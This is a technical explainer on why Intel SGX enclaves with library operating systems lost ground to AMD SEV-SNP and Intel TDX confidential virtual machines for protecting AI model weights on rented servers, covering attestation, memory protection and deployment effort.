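# Why SGX Library Operating Systems Lost Ground to Confidential Virtual Machines for AI Workloads

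## What enclaves, library operating systems and confidential virtual machines are

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the processor shields from the machine's operator and from its other software. Cloud customers use TEEs to run programs on rented hardware without having to trust the company that owns it. Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), one of the first TEEs on ordinary processors, shields a region of a single process, which Intel calls an enclave. Most existing programs cannot run in an enclave without changes, so from 2014 onwards researchers built library operating systems (library OSes), which are libraries that handle a program's system calls themselves so that it can run there unmodified. Gramine, Occlum and SCONE are well-known examples for Linux. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that protects the whole memory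 of a virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both provide this protection.

Since about 2021, AI workloads have moved from enclaves towards confidential VMs, which can also work with confidential GPUs. These GPUs attest themselves and exchange only encrypted data with a TEE on the processor. However, a VM contains far more code than an enclave, and a flaw in any of that code may expose the secret inside the VM. For AI, that secret is often a model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of the model.

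### One model on a rented server

Suppose a company serves a model with 70 billion parameters from a server in someone else's data centre. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up about 140 GB. Encryption protects them on disk and on the network, but the server has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On an ordinary machine, the host can then read the decrypted weights in memory. The host is the machine's operating system and its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), both of which the cloud operator controls.

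A TEE closes this gap. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024), in *Fortify Your Foundations*, ran Llama 2 models in both SGX and TDX and set out a sequence that works for either. For the company it goes as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights, keeps the key, and uploads the encrypted file. The operator can store and copy the file but cannot read it.
2. The company rents a server with a TEE and specifies the software to load there. While the software loads, the hardware records a cryptographic hash of it, the measurement.
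3. The software in the TEE generates a pair of keys and obtains a signed statement that contains the measurement and the public key.
4. The company checks, usually through a verification service, that the signature comes from a genuine TEE and that the measurement equals the value it worked out beforehand. This check of a signed measurement from a distance is remote attestation.
5. The company encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the statement and sends it. The host carries the message but cannot open it, since the private key never leaves the TEE.
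6. The software in the TEE decrypts the weights into its own memory and starts to answer users, who connect over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.

The scheme is older than large language models. Baumann, Peinado and Hunt (2014), in *Shielding applications from an untrusted cloud with Haven*, described nearly the same exchange for an encrypted disk image, although their prototype skipped the attestation and sent the disk key in the clear. In the last step, the data are plaintext only to the code inside the TEE. The processor encrypts them again whenever it writes them to the memory chips, so a thief who taps the memory modules, or moves them to another machine, gets ciphertext.

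Most of the people who could otherwise reach the weights are now shut out. Baumann and colleagues list what a cloud customer normally has to trust: the provider's software, its staff (including cleaners and guards who can touch the hardware), and law enforcement in any country where the data may be stored. None of these parties has the key, though law enforcement could still subpoena the customer. An intruder who takes over the host gains no more access than its administrator has. Chrapek and colleagues also treat the cloud company itself as a threat, since it might secretly substitute a compressed version of the model to save money. Comparing hashes would expose the substitution.

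Several dangers remain. The operator still controls the power, processor time and network, so it can stop the service at any time. The company still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, because all the other protections depend on its signature. The host can infer secrets through side channels, such as timing or cache use. Baumann and colleagues left these out of their threat model, and they noted that SGX reveals to the operating system which memory page each page fault concerns. Users can query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers; Chrapek and colleagues set this attack aside because it scales poorly to large models. A TEE also does not protect the weights from the code that runs inside it. If a bug in the inference server lets a crafted request read the server's memory, the attacker receives the weights over the channel that the company set up for its customers.

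SGX protects memory less well against physical attacks than it once did. The original version kept a tree of hashes over enclave memory that let the processor detect any change. According to Gramine's *Introduction to SGX*, Intel dropped the tree when it brought a redesigned SGX to its server processors. Its Ice Lake server chips have no integrity protection for memory. Sapphire Rapids chips attach a 28-bit code to each cache line, but an attacker with a device wired between processor and memory could brute-force the code or bypass it by replaying old data. This weaker guarantee matches that of AMD SEV-SNP, so the enclave has lost its advantage over the confidential VM on this point. In return, enclaves can be much larger. The first version of SGX had a protected page cache of 128 MB, less than a thousandth of what the 140 GB of weights need, and an enclave that outgrew it had to swap pages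 in and out, which slowed it greatly. On the newer server chips, the cache can be almost any size.

### Enclaves and the split program

An SGX enclave is a contiguous range of addresses inside an otherwise ordinary process. The operating system still decides which physical pages back it, but on every access the processor checks that enclave code is running, that the page belongs to this enclave, and that it is mapped at the expected address. Enclave code can read the memory of the surrounding process, but the rest of the process cannot read enclave memory. According to Intel's SGX development kit reference, outside code can call an enclave function only through a special instruction that performs several protection checks.

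An enclave lacks an operating system. Programs constantly ask the kernel to open files, send packets or allocate memory, and each such request, called a system call, switches the processor to a higher privilege level. SGX forbids instructions that do this inside an enclave, so the enclave has to exit, let code outside make the call, and take the result back in. Tsai, Porter and Vij (2017) explain in *Graphene-SGX* that the ban is a security measure, because it lets code in the enclave check the kernel's results before the program uses them.

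The checks matter because the kernel may be hostile. It might respond to a request for fresh memory with the address of memory already in use, causing the program to overwrite its own data. Researchers call these Iago attacks, and they are hard to rule out one by one. Baumann and colleagues counted more than 300 system calls in Linux and well over 1,000 in Windows, none designed with a malicious kernel in mind.

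Intel first had developers split each program, putting the sensitive part in the enclave and leaving the rest outside. A call into the enclave is an ECALL, and a call out of it is an OCALL. The developer decides where to split the program and writes the code on both sides. According to the documentation of Occlum (2023), even a program that prints "Hello World" takes hundreds of lines this way, though the estimate may be biased because Occlum is an alternative to this approach.

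Splitting a program also allows new attacks, because the host controls the channel through which the parts call each other. *PANOPLY* (Shinde, Le Tien and colleagues, 2017) describes a database client that asks a second enclave whether a server's certificate is valid. The operating system can discard the answer "false" and replay a "true" from an earlier run. The PANOPLY system protects such calls automatically, and porting four real programs and libraries to it took an average of 905 changed lines each.

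The split makes sense for a small secret. For example, a web server can keep its cryptographic keys in an enclave and handle client requests outside it. But the 140 GB of weights are used in nearly every multiplication the server performs, and code outside the enclave could not read them. Most of the numerical code would therefore have to move into the enclave too. Earlier systems have placed only some stages of a model in a TEE, but Chrapek and colleagues judge that most of these gave weaker security.

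### The library operating system

Baumann and colleagues had already taken the opposite approach with Haven, which put everything in the enclave. It ran unmodified copies of SQL Server and the Apache web server together with a version of Windows 8 that Microsoft had reworked into a library. When the program makes a system call, the library handles it inside the enclave where it can and calls the host only for basic resources such as threads, memory pages and raw storage. A shield module below the library checks what the host returns. This design cut the interface with the host from more than a thousand calls to 22. Baumann's team built Haven on an emulator, before they had SGX hardware, and estimated a slowdown of 31 to 54% compared with a virtual machine.

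The Linux systems followed within a few years:

- Graphene-SGX, which its developers later renamed Gramine, did for unmodified Linux programs what Haven had done for Windows ones.
- SCONE, which Arnautov, Trach and colleagues (2016), in *SCONE*, built for Docker containers, draws the line at the C standard library and shields the calls that pass through it.
- Occlum, a library OS in the Rust language, runs several processes within one enclave.

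Gramine's developers call all of these "lift-and-shift", meaning that the user moves an existing program into the TEE without rewriting it. *Rapid Deployment of Confidential Cloud Applications with Gramine* states that SCONE and Occlum still require recompilation, but Occlum's own documentation allows ordinary binaries that meet a few conditions, such as never calling fork, the usual Linux way to start a new process.

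Gramine requires its user to supply a manifest, a configuration file for each application. The manifest sets the size of the enclave, the number of threads and the program to start, and it lists the files that the program may open. It includes a SHA-256 hash of each "trusted" file, such as a code library, and Gramine refuses to open the file if the hash does not match. Chrapek and colleagues mistakenly describe trusted files as ones that load without checks. The manifest can also allow other files without this check, and the host can tamper with those. It can also specify how Gramine conducts attestation and where it fetches decryption keys.

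In the running example, the manifest would set an enclave large enough for 140 GB plus working memory, list the Python interpreter and the PyTorch libraries by hash, and name the encrypted weights and the source of their key. The user signs the manifest, and the processor includes it in the measurement. Attestation therefore covers the application as well as the platform. Haven's measurement covered only its shield and settings and was the same for any application, while a Graphene-SGX measurement is unique to one combination of program and libraries. If a cloud administrator changed a listed hash to admit an altered library, the measurement would change too, and the company would withhold the key.

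### How much code to trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protected data to stay secret. It includes the processor in every design, but the amount of software in it grows from enclaves to library operating systems to confidential virtual machines.

In a split program, the protected code consists of the functions the developer chose to put in the enclave, along with some support code. With a library OS, it includes the whole program, every library the program loads, and the library OS itself. Chrapek and colleagues, for example, ran PyTorch, Intel's extensions for it and Gramine in their SGX enclave. A confidential VM also holds the whole program and its libraries, but replaces the library OS with a complete guest operating system, made up of the guest kernel (the kernel that runs inside the virtual machine), its drivers,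 and the services of a distribution such as Ubuntu. The user has less work to do with a library OS than with a split program, and less still with a confidential VM. In a confidential VM, nobody has to write a manifest or find out which files the program opens, because the program runs as it would on an ordinary Linux machine.

A library OS now looks small next to a confidential VM, but its early critics thought it added too much code to the enclave. Shinde and colleagues objected that it bundled a program with millions of lines of operating-system code, far more than anyone could formally verify. Melara, Freedman and Bowman (2019) argued that developers who put a library OS in the enclave to avoid refactoring expose their data to bugs in third-party code. SCONE's developers had earlier estimated that a library OS makes the trusted computing base (TCB) five times as large.

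Tsai and colleagues replied that much of the gap came from what each side counted, particularly the choice of C library. Without that library, they counted 53,000 lines for Graphene, 20,000 for PANOPLY and 97,000 for SCONE. They also argued that a thin layer keeps the TCB small by passing more requests to the host, and that each request is another chance for an Iago attack, whereas a library OS handles most requests inside the enclave. Graphene-SGX needed 28 calls to the host. Tsai and colleagues classed 18 as safe, because the enclave can check the answer, and only two, both involving files and directories, as open to attack by the host. These are the developers' assessments of their own system, and the count of calls does not measure bugs in the code inside the enclave.

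The dispute concerns the smaller part of the problem for the company with the 140 GB of weights, because PyTorch and the inference server have to run inside whichever layer it chooses, and none of the three line counts includes them.

"Shielding Applications from an Untrusted Cloud with Haven" states that the goal was "not to minimise the TCB" but to let customers trust a public cloud as much as a private data centre. Its case for accepting a large TCB was that customers could inspect and update all the code in the enclave. The same argument applies to a confidential VM, where the customer also chooses the guest kernel. The paper even said that hardware isolating entire virtual machines would be desirable for cloud use, because it would support complete guest operating systems. Haven's library OS already contained a large part of Windows, so moving from Haven to a confidential VM would have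 replaced one large operating system with another. Moving from Gramine is a bigger change, because Gramine implements only about 170 of Linux's roughly 360 system calls, according to Kowalczyk and colleagues. A confidential VM would add the rest, along with the kernel code that implements them.

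## Intel's removal of SGX from Core processors

Intel introduced SGX in 2015 with the sixth generation of its Core processors, the chips in ordinary desktop PCs and laptops, and dropped it with the 11th. Intel (2022) lists SGX under "Deprecated Technologies" in the datasheet for the 11th-generation desktop chips, which went on sale in 2021. The 12th-generation datasheet (Intel, 2025) lists it among technologies that the processor no longer supports. Both documents are late revisions, but Intel first published the 12th-generation datasheet in October 2021 and its revision log records no change to the list since then, so the entry is probably as old as the datasheet.

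In its support pages, Intel treats every Core chip from the 11th generation onwards as lacking SGX, but its product page for the Core i9-11900KB, an 11th-generation chip, lists SGX as "Yes with Intel ME". This listing may be an exception or an error.

### Intel's reasons and other people's

Intel has said little about why it removed SGX from Core processors. In *Rising to the Challenge*, Anil Rao, an Intel vice-president, wrote that on PCs the company had "shifted our security roadmap away from Intel SGX" towards "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its PC partners. He did not name these technologies or explain what SGX lacked. His post is undated, but by 25 January 2022 Intel was referring customers to it when they asked whether its Xeon server processors would lose SGX too. HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022), from the same month, gives the official explanation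 as "market reasons". Rao does not use that phrase, though his mention of PC partners and "client use cases" comes close to it.

The press mostly blamed the removal on security flaws. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* stated as fact that vulnerabilities had led to it. Wccftech's *Intel Rocket Lake & Alder Lake CPUs are incapable of playing Blu-ray* guessed the same and claimed that Intel had never explained its decision. Inverse's *Intel is cutting Blu-Ray support from next-gen processors* listed several attacks on SGX, but also pointed to shrinking demand for its best-known consumer use, playing films on disc. No title sold a million Blu-ray discs in 2021, down from nearly 20 a decade earlier.

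Security flaws alone are a poor explanation for the removal, because Intel kept SGX on servers, which had similar flaws. Alfonso Maruccia's *After deprecation, Intel's SGX technology is still messing with users' security* covers the advisories that Intel issued in February 2023. One medium-severity flaw affected 9th and 10th generation Core processors as well as server chips, while another, which Intel rated high, affected only server chips. If Intel had judged SGX too broken to sell, it would have had more reason to withdraw it from servers, where customers pay for protection from the machine's operator.

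Flaws could still have mattered more on PCs. The person with the most to gain from breaking an enclave on a PC is often its owner, who has physical access to the machine, unlimited time, and the ability to refuse security updates. Intel also had to keep patching a feature that very few PC programs used. The commercial and security explanations are therefore compatible, because attacks made SGX more expensive to maintain while it earned Intel little on PCs. This seems the most likely explanation, but Intel has published nothing that confirms it.

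### What stopped working on PCs

Owners of newer PCs noticed the change when their Ultra HD Blu-ray discs would not play. These discs hold copy-protected 4K films, and licensed players such as CyberLink's PowerDVD relied on SGX to decode them. Intel confirmed in 2022 and again in September 2024 that the discs cannot play on systems with 11th-generation Core processors or newer. Ordinary 1080p Blu-ray discs still play, although Inverse reported otherwise. The change probably affected few people, since most PCs no longer had a disc drive.

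A company that wants to ship a model to its customers' PCs has a similar problem to the film studio's. Both send out an encrypted file that customers may use but must not copy, and the program decrypts it on a machine the customer controls. An enclave could protect the decrypted file from the PC's owner as it does from a cloud operator, but new Core processors no longer offer one. The 12th-generation datasheet does list memory encryption, but the operating system can still read what the program has decrypted.

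The removal made little difference for large models, which were already barely practical to run in an enclave on a Core processor. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, about 27 times the 128 MB page cache of the first SGX. An enclave on a Core chip also could not have used the PC's graphics card without sending data outside the enclave. The removal was a real loss only for small models, such as a speech recogniser with 20 million parameters, which needs about 20 MB at 8 bits per weight and would have fitted in the cache.

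Since Intel removed SGX from its Core processors, developers who want to run PyTorch in an enclave with Gramine can no longer test the finished result on a new laptop. Intel's development kit has a simulation mode, and Gramine can run a program without SGX, which is enough to find a missing library or an unsupported system call. Neither can produce a genuine attestation or show how fast the program will run in a real enclave, so developers have to rent or buy an SGX server. Laptops do not offer confidential VMs either, but developers who plan to use a confidential VM need the special hardware less, because their software runs on a normal guest kernel and they can test most of it in an ordinary virtual machine.

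Older PCs that still have SGX later lost the usual way to prove to a remote party that their enclaves are genuine. They used a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Intel described as meant for PCs and workstations. Each processor held a signing key that belonged to a group, so its signature could show that it came from a genuine chip without identifying which one. The remote party sent the signed statement to an Intel web service, which checked it. Intel shut the service down on 2 April 2025, explaining that many of the products that depended on it were past the end of their servicing life. An enclave on a 2019 laptop still runs, but a company can no longer use this service to check that the enclave is genuine before sending it a key.

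According to Intel, all consumer processors with SGX support EPID, but its main server line, Xeon Scalable, has used only the replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), since the third generation. DCAP relies on ordinary ECDSA signatures. A data centre can fetch the certificates for its processors from Intel and store them locally, and customers can then check signatures without contacting Intel each time. Intel said that data-centre customers wanted more control and less dependence on its infrastructure. The end of EPID therefore affected a company running a model on a modern server only if it had old verification code to replace.

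### What stayed on servers

While Intel was removing SGX from PCs, it was greatly increasing the amount of memory SGX could protect on servers. According to Microsoft's *DCsv2-series*, the older DCsv2 machines in its Azure cloud ran on the Xeon E-2288G, a small server chip from the Coffee Lake family, which also included desktop processors. They had between 28 and 168 MiB of protected memory. The newer DCsv3 machines use third-generation Xeon Scalable chips and have 4 to 256 GiB. Microsoft's *Public preview* (2021) put the increase at 1,500 times, which matches the ratio between the largest machines of each series. The 140 GB of weights in the running example take up about 130 GiB, nearly 800 times what the largest DCsv2 machine could hold. They are slightly too large for the 24-core DCsv3, which has 128 GiB, but fit in the 32-core machine with about 60 GiB to spare.

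Companies were already using server enclaves for AI. Rao gave the example of the University of California, San Francisco, which used an SGX-based service to validate algorithms for medical devices on data from several other parties. The service protected the patients' privacy and the intellectual property in the model. Intel's product brief for SGX suggests development kits for new applications and a library OS for existing ones.

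Rao promised that SGX would continue in "future single- and multi-socket Intel Xeon platforms", and Intel has so far kept that promise with Sapphire Rapids, the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable, and the newer Xeon 6. Support after Xeon 6 is less certain. When a customer asked on Intel's forum whether the company would give SGX up, a support agent replied that server processors "continue to support SGX" but would not comment on future roadmaps.

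Intel has been removing parts of the SGX software while continuing to maintain it. According to Intel, version 2.28 of the development kit keeps ECDSA attestation but drops the EPID code and the launch enclave, which Intel once used to control which enclaves could start on a machine. The SGX driver now in the Linux kernel makes the launch enclave unnecessary. Windows users face a larger loss, as Intel (2026) expects, in release notes dated March 2026, to end service updates for the Windows versions of the development kit, the platform software and DCAP by the end of the year. The Linux versions are not affected, so this decision has little effect on Gramine, Occlum and SCONE, which all target Linux programs.

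Azure is also cutting back. Microsoft scheduled the DCsv2 series for retirement on 30 June 2026, when any remaining machines would stop working, and stopped accepting new subscriptions a year before that date. Customers who want to keep their enclaves can move to DCdsv3, a variant of DCsv3 with a local disk, in 22 regions. Microsoft will not add DCsv3 or DCdsv3 to new regions. DCdsv3 is not available in four regions that had DCsv2, so customers there have to move their enclaves elsewhere.

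In its migration guide, Microsoft recommends confidential VMs to anyone who wants to "lift and shift" a workload, and confidential containers to those whose software already runs in containers. Microsoft also promises to concentrate on such products, with more memory per processor core and worldwide availability. The enclave machines it recommends date from 2021, while the confidential VMs include a generation that was still in preview when Microsoft wrote the guide. Azure has thus kept SGX for existing users and put its new investment elsewhere. Rao named Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud and OVH as other clouds that offered SGX, and their plans may differ.

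### How far the removal explains the loss in data centres

Intel's removal of SGX from Core processors could have hurt SGX on servers in two ways. It left fewer programmers with SGX on their own machines, which over time means fewer tools, fewer bug reports and fewer people who know how to write a manifest. It also made customers doubt that SGX had a future, which is why Intel published a support page on whether Xeon would be next. The question on the forum came from the same worry. But neither page shows that anyone abandoned a server enclave because of the removal.

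The dates suggest that customers' wish for less porting work was another cause. On 2 November 2021, more than two months before the January 2022 press reports about the removal, Microsoft announced its DCsv3 machines, which offered 1,500 times as much enclave memory. Microsoft wrote in the same announcement that many customers wanted protection "at the VM-level" so that they could move existing virtual machines without changes. Microsoft had an interest in selling them the new product, so its account of what they wanted deserves some caution, but the announcement shows at least that the company was planning for confidential VMs before the removal became widely known.

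Confidential VMs provide stronger evidence. Neither Intel nor AMD offers them on consumer processors, yet they gained ground in data centres, so a TEE can evidently succeed on servers without being available on laptops. Even if Intel had kept SGX on Core, a company with 140 GB of weights would still have needed a Xeon, a manifest and a library OS that supported its software. SGX probably lost some developers and goodwill because of the removal, but this can account for only a small part of the move to confidential VMs.

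Customers who feared that Intel would drop SGX from servers also had a technical reason for reassurance, because Intel's own confidential VM technology, TDX, relies on SGX for attestation. Dark Reading reported that TDX "leverages" SGX while covering a wider range of uses, including AI in virtual machines. When a TDX guest asks for proof of its measurement, the processor produces a report that only the same machine can check. The host passes the report to the TD Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave that Intel wrote. This enclave verifies the report and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel, so that a remote customer can check it.

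A server therefore needs working SGX to attest a TDX guest in the usual way. Intel's DCAP software includes the quoting enclave for Linux and a library that verifies attestation statements from both SGX and TDX. If the company with the weights moves from Gramine to TDX, its own program no longer runs in an enclave, but its trusted computing base still includes the quoting enclave. An attacker who extracted that enclave's signing key could forge the statement that persuades the company to send the key that decrypts its weights.

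## AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which protect a whole virtual machine

A hypervisor normally allocates memory and processor time to its virtual machines, emulates their disks and network cards, and can read and modify everything inside the VMs. SEV-SNP and TDX let the hypervisor keep managing VMs but block its access to their contents. In AMD's design, according to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, the hypervisor chooses how much memory each VM gets but cannot see or modify what that memory holds.

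In 2016, AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts each VM's memory with its own key. A year later it added SEV-ES, which also encrypts a VM's processor registers whenever the hypervisor takes over. Both assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, meaning an honest operator running buggy software. Researchers then extracted data from VMs protected by these early versions and injected code into them. AMD (2020) described SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), which treats the hypervisor as malicious. Intel's later TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) makes a similar assumption about the host.

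### A key for each guest

In both designs, the processor generates a random AES key when a guest starts. Engines in the memory controllers use this key to encrypt data the guest writes to its private memory and decrypt the data when the guest reads it. No software can read the key.

The guest marks each memory page as private or shared with the host. On AMD, it sets the C-bit in its page tables to 1 for private pages and 0 for shared ones. Intel also has a bit for sharing, but selects the encryption key using a number in the top bits of the physical address. If software outside TDX's protected mode uses an address containing a guest's key number, the processor raises an exception.

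The supply of key numbers limits how many guests a server can run. A sample log in Canonical's setup guide, *Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) on Ubuntu*, shows 64 private key numbers. TDX keeps one for itself, so that machine could run at most 63 guests at once. AMD's EPYC 9004 series has 1,006 keys, up from 509 on the 7003 series, according to AMD's software repository. The limit matters more to the operator than to a company that rents one very large VM.

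When the host tries to read private memory, AMD's processor returns ciphertext, on the reasoning that encryption already protects the data. Intel's returns zeros. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga et al., 2023) explains that Intel does this because an observer who can see ciphertext can tell when the guest changes a value, and may learn something from that.

### How the hypervisor could move pages, and what stops it

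Encryption alone does not stop the host from changing memory. Without the key, the host can still overwrite a page with junk, or save a page's ciphertext and put it back later so that the guest reads stale data. It can also tamper with address translation. The guest's own page tables translate a program's address into a "guest physical" address, and a second set of tables, traditionally controlled by the hypervisor, translates that into a real location in memory. A malicious hypervisor could edit the second set to map one guest page to different locations at different times, so that some of the guest's writes would seem to vanish.

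AMD addresses this with the reverse map table (RMP), which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of memory. The 140 GB of weights need about 34 million entries, or about 550 MB. Each entry records who owns the page and, if a guest owns it, the guest address where the page belongs. The processor checks the entry on every write and on every access that an SEV-SNP guest makes to private memory, though it caches the results. Only the owner can write to a page, so no one else can overwrite it with junk or replay old data. Each entry holds only one guest address, so two guest pages cannot map to the same physical page.

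The table does not by itself prevent the opposite trick, in which one guest page leads to two physical pages. For that, AMD relies on the guest. Its white paper works through the attack:

1. The hypervisor assigns physical page X to guest address A. The guest confirms this with an instruction called PVALIDATE, which only a guest can use and only on its own memory, and the hardware sets a "validated" bit in X's entry.
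2. The hypervisor assigns another physical page, Y, to the same address A. A new entry always starts with the bit cleared.
3. The hypervisor edits its page tables so that A now leads to Y.
4. The guest uses address A again. The processor finds that Y lacks the validated bit and raises an exception inside the guest.
5. The guest kernel has already validated A, so it knows that something is wrong and can shut the VM down.

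The last step works only if the guest kernel does not respond by validating A again, because it would then accept the swapped page. AMD therefore asks guests never to validate an address twice, and suggests that they validate all their memory at boot and refuse to validate any afterwards.

Intel instead gives each TDX guest two extended page tables (EPTs). The Secure EPT maps private pages, which the processor encrypts with the guest's own key, and only Intel's TDX module, a piece of trusted software, can edit it. The Shared EPT maps shared pages, and the hypervisor still controls it. To give a guest private memory, the hypervisor picks physical pages and calls the module to add them, and the module checks its own table to ensure that no page belongs to more than one guest. As on AMD, the guest must accept a page before using it.

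TDX also detects writes that bypass the module. Each 64-byte line of memory has an owner bit, which the hardware sets when a guest writes the line and clears when anything outside TDX does. If the host overwrites a line that holds model weights, the guest stops the next time it reads that line, and the module never lets it run again. The host can therefore crash the inference server but cannot make it compute with altered weights.

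Someone with direct access to the memory chips could defeat the owner bit by rewriting a line and its bit together. TDX can guard against this with the 28-bit code on each line. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis et al., 2024) describes the code as on by default, but Canonical's sample BIOS settings turn memory integrity off. AMD's threat model excludes tampering on the memory bus of a running machine.

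### AMD's secure processor and Intel's module

SEV-SNP and TDX both need a trusted component to create guests, handle keys and attest to measurements, in addition to the checks that the main processor cores make on every memory access. In SEV-SNP, this component is the AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm-based controller on the same chip as the main cores, with its own memory and AMD-signed firmware. The hypervisor has to call it to launch a guest.

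Intel's TDX module runs on the main cores, in a new processor mode called SEAM (Secure Arbitration Mode) that only the module and its guests use. The module occupies a reserved range of memory, and a chain of Intel-signed loaders checks its signature before installing it. Whenever a guest stops, control passes to the module, which saves the guest's registers in encrypted memory before the hypervisor can run. Intel publishes the module's source code, but Cheng and colleagues point out that customers still have to trust that Intel built the signed version from that code.

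The hypervisor sometimes needs information from the guest, for instance when it emulates a device. On an ordinary VM, it reads the guest's registers. Under SEV-SNP and TDX, the processor or the TDX module instead raises an exception inside the guest, and a handler in the guest kernel passes on only the values the hypervisor needs. The guest kernel therefore needs code specific to confidential VMs, but PyTorch and the inference server do not.

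### Measuring what the guest starts with

On AMD, the hypervisor gives the secure processor the first pages of the guest, which normally hold its firmware. The secure processor hashes the pages' contents, addresses and types into a launch digest. These pages arrive unencrypted, so they must not contain secrets. The guest can later request an attestation report that includes the digest. The secure processor signs the report itself, without an SGX enclave, using a key that AMD derives from a secret in the chip and the machine's current firmware versions. Old firmware with a known flaw cannot produce the signature of a newer version, so the company that owns the model weights can refuse to send its decryption key to an unpatched machine.

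Intel's equivalent of the launch digest is a register called MRTD (Measurement of Trust Domain). As the hypervisor adds the initial pages, the TDX module hashes the address of each page and then its contents, 256 bytes at a time, into the register, and then closes it to further changes. This too usually covers only the firmware. For everything that loads afterwards, TDX has four runtime registers (RTMRs), which software can extend but never set to a value of its choice:

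new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new hash)

A program cannot erase the record of what loaded before it. By convention, register 0 records the firmware's settings, and register 1 records the kernel, its boot parameters and the initrd, the small file system that a Linux kernel unpacks first. Register 2 is for the operating system's applications, and register 3 has no fixed use.

SEV-SNP has no such registers, but it supports "measured direct boot", in which the hypervisor places hashes of the kernel, initrd and boot parameters in the initial memory so that the launch digest includes them. Other systems record the later stages in a virtual version of the TPM, a security chip that stores measurements. The hypervisor normally emulates this chip, but a confidential VM does not trust the hypervisor, so AMD lets a guest run the virtual TPM in a privileged layer within its own protected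 memory.

### Devices and the shared buffer

Disks and network cards cannot read private memory, so the guest has to copy outgoing data into shared pages for the device to read, and copy incoming data from shared pages into private memory. This staging area is called swiotlb in Linux and a bounce buffer in most of the literature. Misono and colleagues used a 1 GB buffer in their tests. Loading the weights from disk would fill a buffer of that size at least 140 times, and the extra copying takes time.

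The host can read anything in the buffer. The weights file stays protected because the company encrypted it beforehand and the guest decrypts it only after copying it into private memory. Encrypted connections also protect the users' questions and answers. But if the inference server writes its log to an unencrypted disk, the hardware does not stop the host from reading it.

Incoming data are also a danger. Driver authors have mostly assumed that a network card reports packet lengths correctly. In a confidential VM, drivers have to check every value a device supplies, stop waiting for devices that don't respond, and avoid reading a value twice, since the host could change it between reads. For this reason, Linux allows only a limited number of hardened drivers in a TDX guest. A library OS has a much narrower boundary with the host to protect.

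Newer processors can let an attested device access private memory directly, a feature AMD calls SEV-TIO and Intel calls TDX Connect. The 4th-generation EPYC and 5th-generation Xeon chips that Misono and colleagues tested lack it, which affects how GPUs attach to a confidential VM.

### Processors, clouds and Linux

AMD began shipping its third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP, in early 2021. Intel's first desktop chips without SGX went on sale the same year. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* lists SEV-SNP machines on Microsoft Azure, where they became generally available in 2022, and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, which both announced support in 2023. Intel offered TDX as a private preview on its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable chips and opened it to everyone with the fifth. According to Misono and colleagues, major cloud providers had started to offer both SEV-SNP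 and TDX instances by the end of 2024.

On Azure, Microsoft adds a "paravisor", a small software layer that runs inside the protected virtual machine and hides most of SEV-SNP from the guest operating system. Customers can then move older systems with little effort. However, the paravisor puts some of Microsoft's code back in the customer's trusted computing base.

A confidential VM needs support from both the guest kernel and the host kernel. Mainline Linux has supported both designs as a guest since version 5.19 in 2022, but host support took longer. Phoronix's *Initial AMD SEV-SNP KVM Guest VM Support Merged Into Linux 6.11* reported in July 2024 that KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, could run SEV-SNP guests, though it could not yet load signing keys for attestation into the firmware. Host support for TDX followed in Linux 6.16. The *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kvm/vmx/tdx.h*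 records that Linus Torvalds merged it on 29 May 2025, in more than 100 commits and about 6,000 lines. Before host support was merged, operators had to use patched kernels, as Misono and colleagues did with software from AMD and Intel.

Linux distributions then needed time to turn the TDX code on. At first the kernel could not be built with both TDX hosting and kexec, a feature that starts a new kernel directly from the running one. Fedora's developers had to bring in a separate fix before they could enable TDX on kernel 6.17, according to *Confidential Virtualization Host for Intel TDX*. Ubuntu has supported TDX hosts without extra packages since version 25.10, but Canonical planned only partial attestation support for 26.04, its 2026 long-term support release.

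Work on the AMD side was also unfinished in mid-2026, when AMD's repository still carried patches under review for mainline Linux, including one that lets private guest memory use large pages. Large pages matter for a large model because the weights fill about 34 million pages of 4 KB but fewer than 70,000 pages of 2 MB. A company that rents a confidential VM has generally had the kernel support it needs since 2022, while one that runs its own servers has had it in mainline for only a year or two.

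### Deploying the model by each route

Suppose the company's engineer has an inference server that works on ordinary Linux. To run it with Gramine, the engineer has to write the manifest of files, threads and memory. The engineer can easily miss a file that the server rarely opens and not notice until the server fails. The engineer may also have to replace a library or change its settings to avoid a system call that Gramine lacks or to reduce slow calls out of the enclave. Upgrading PyTorch can mean repeating some of this work.

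With TDX, the engineer can run a script from Canonical that builds an Ubuntu image, or another that converts an existing Ubuntu VM. Building an image takes no special hardware, only a machine with Ubuntu 22.04 or newer. The guest runs Ubuntu's normal kernel with all its system calls, and an option in the script installs ollama, a program for running language models, together with Llama 3. *CONFBENCH*, by De Murtas, D'Elia and colleagues, likewise reports that programmers can move standard applications into confidential VMs with minimal extra effort. Setting up the physical machines was time-consuming, however, and the study's TDX guests ran up to ten times too slowly until Intel upgraded the firmware. A customer who rents the VM leaves these problems to the cloud provider.

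Canonical's script builds an image suitable only for testing. Its root password is 123456 by default, and the engineer logs in over a network that the operator controls. An operator who knows the password could log in and copy the weights out of memory, even though the memory is encrypted. The script also leaves out the attestation software unless the engineer asks for it. Gramine's user does not have these problems, because an enclave has no login service unless someone adds one.

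The engineer then has to protect the disk. SEV-SNP and TDX cover only data in use, and AMD "highly recommends" adding full disk encryption. The disk key cannot be stored in the image because the operator can read the part that boots first. Cheng and colleagues describe a solution for TDX. A small program in the initrd attests to a server that the company runs elsewhere, receives the disk key and unlocks the disk that holds the weights.

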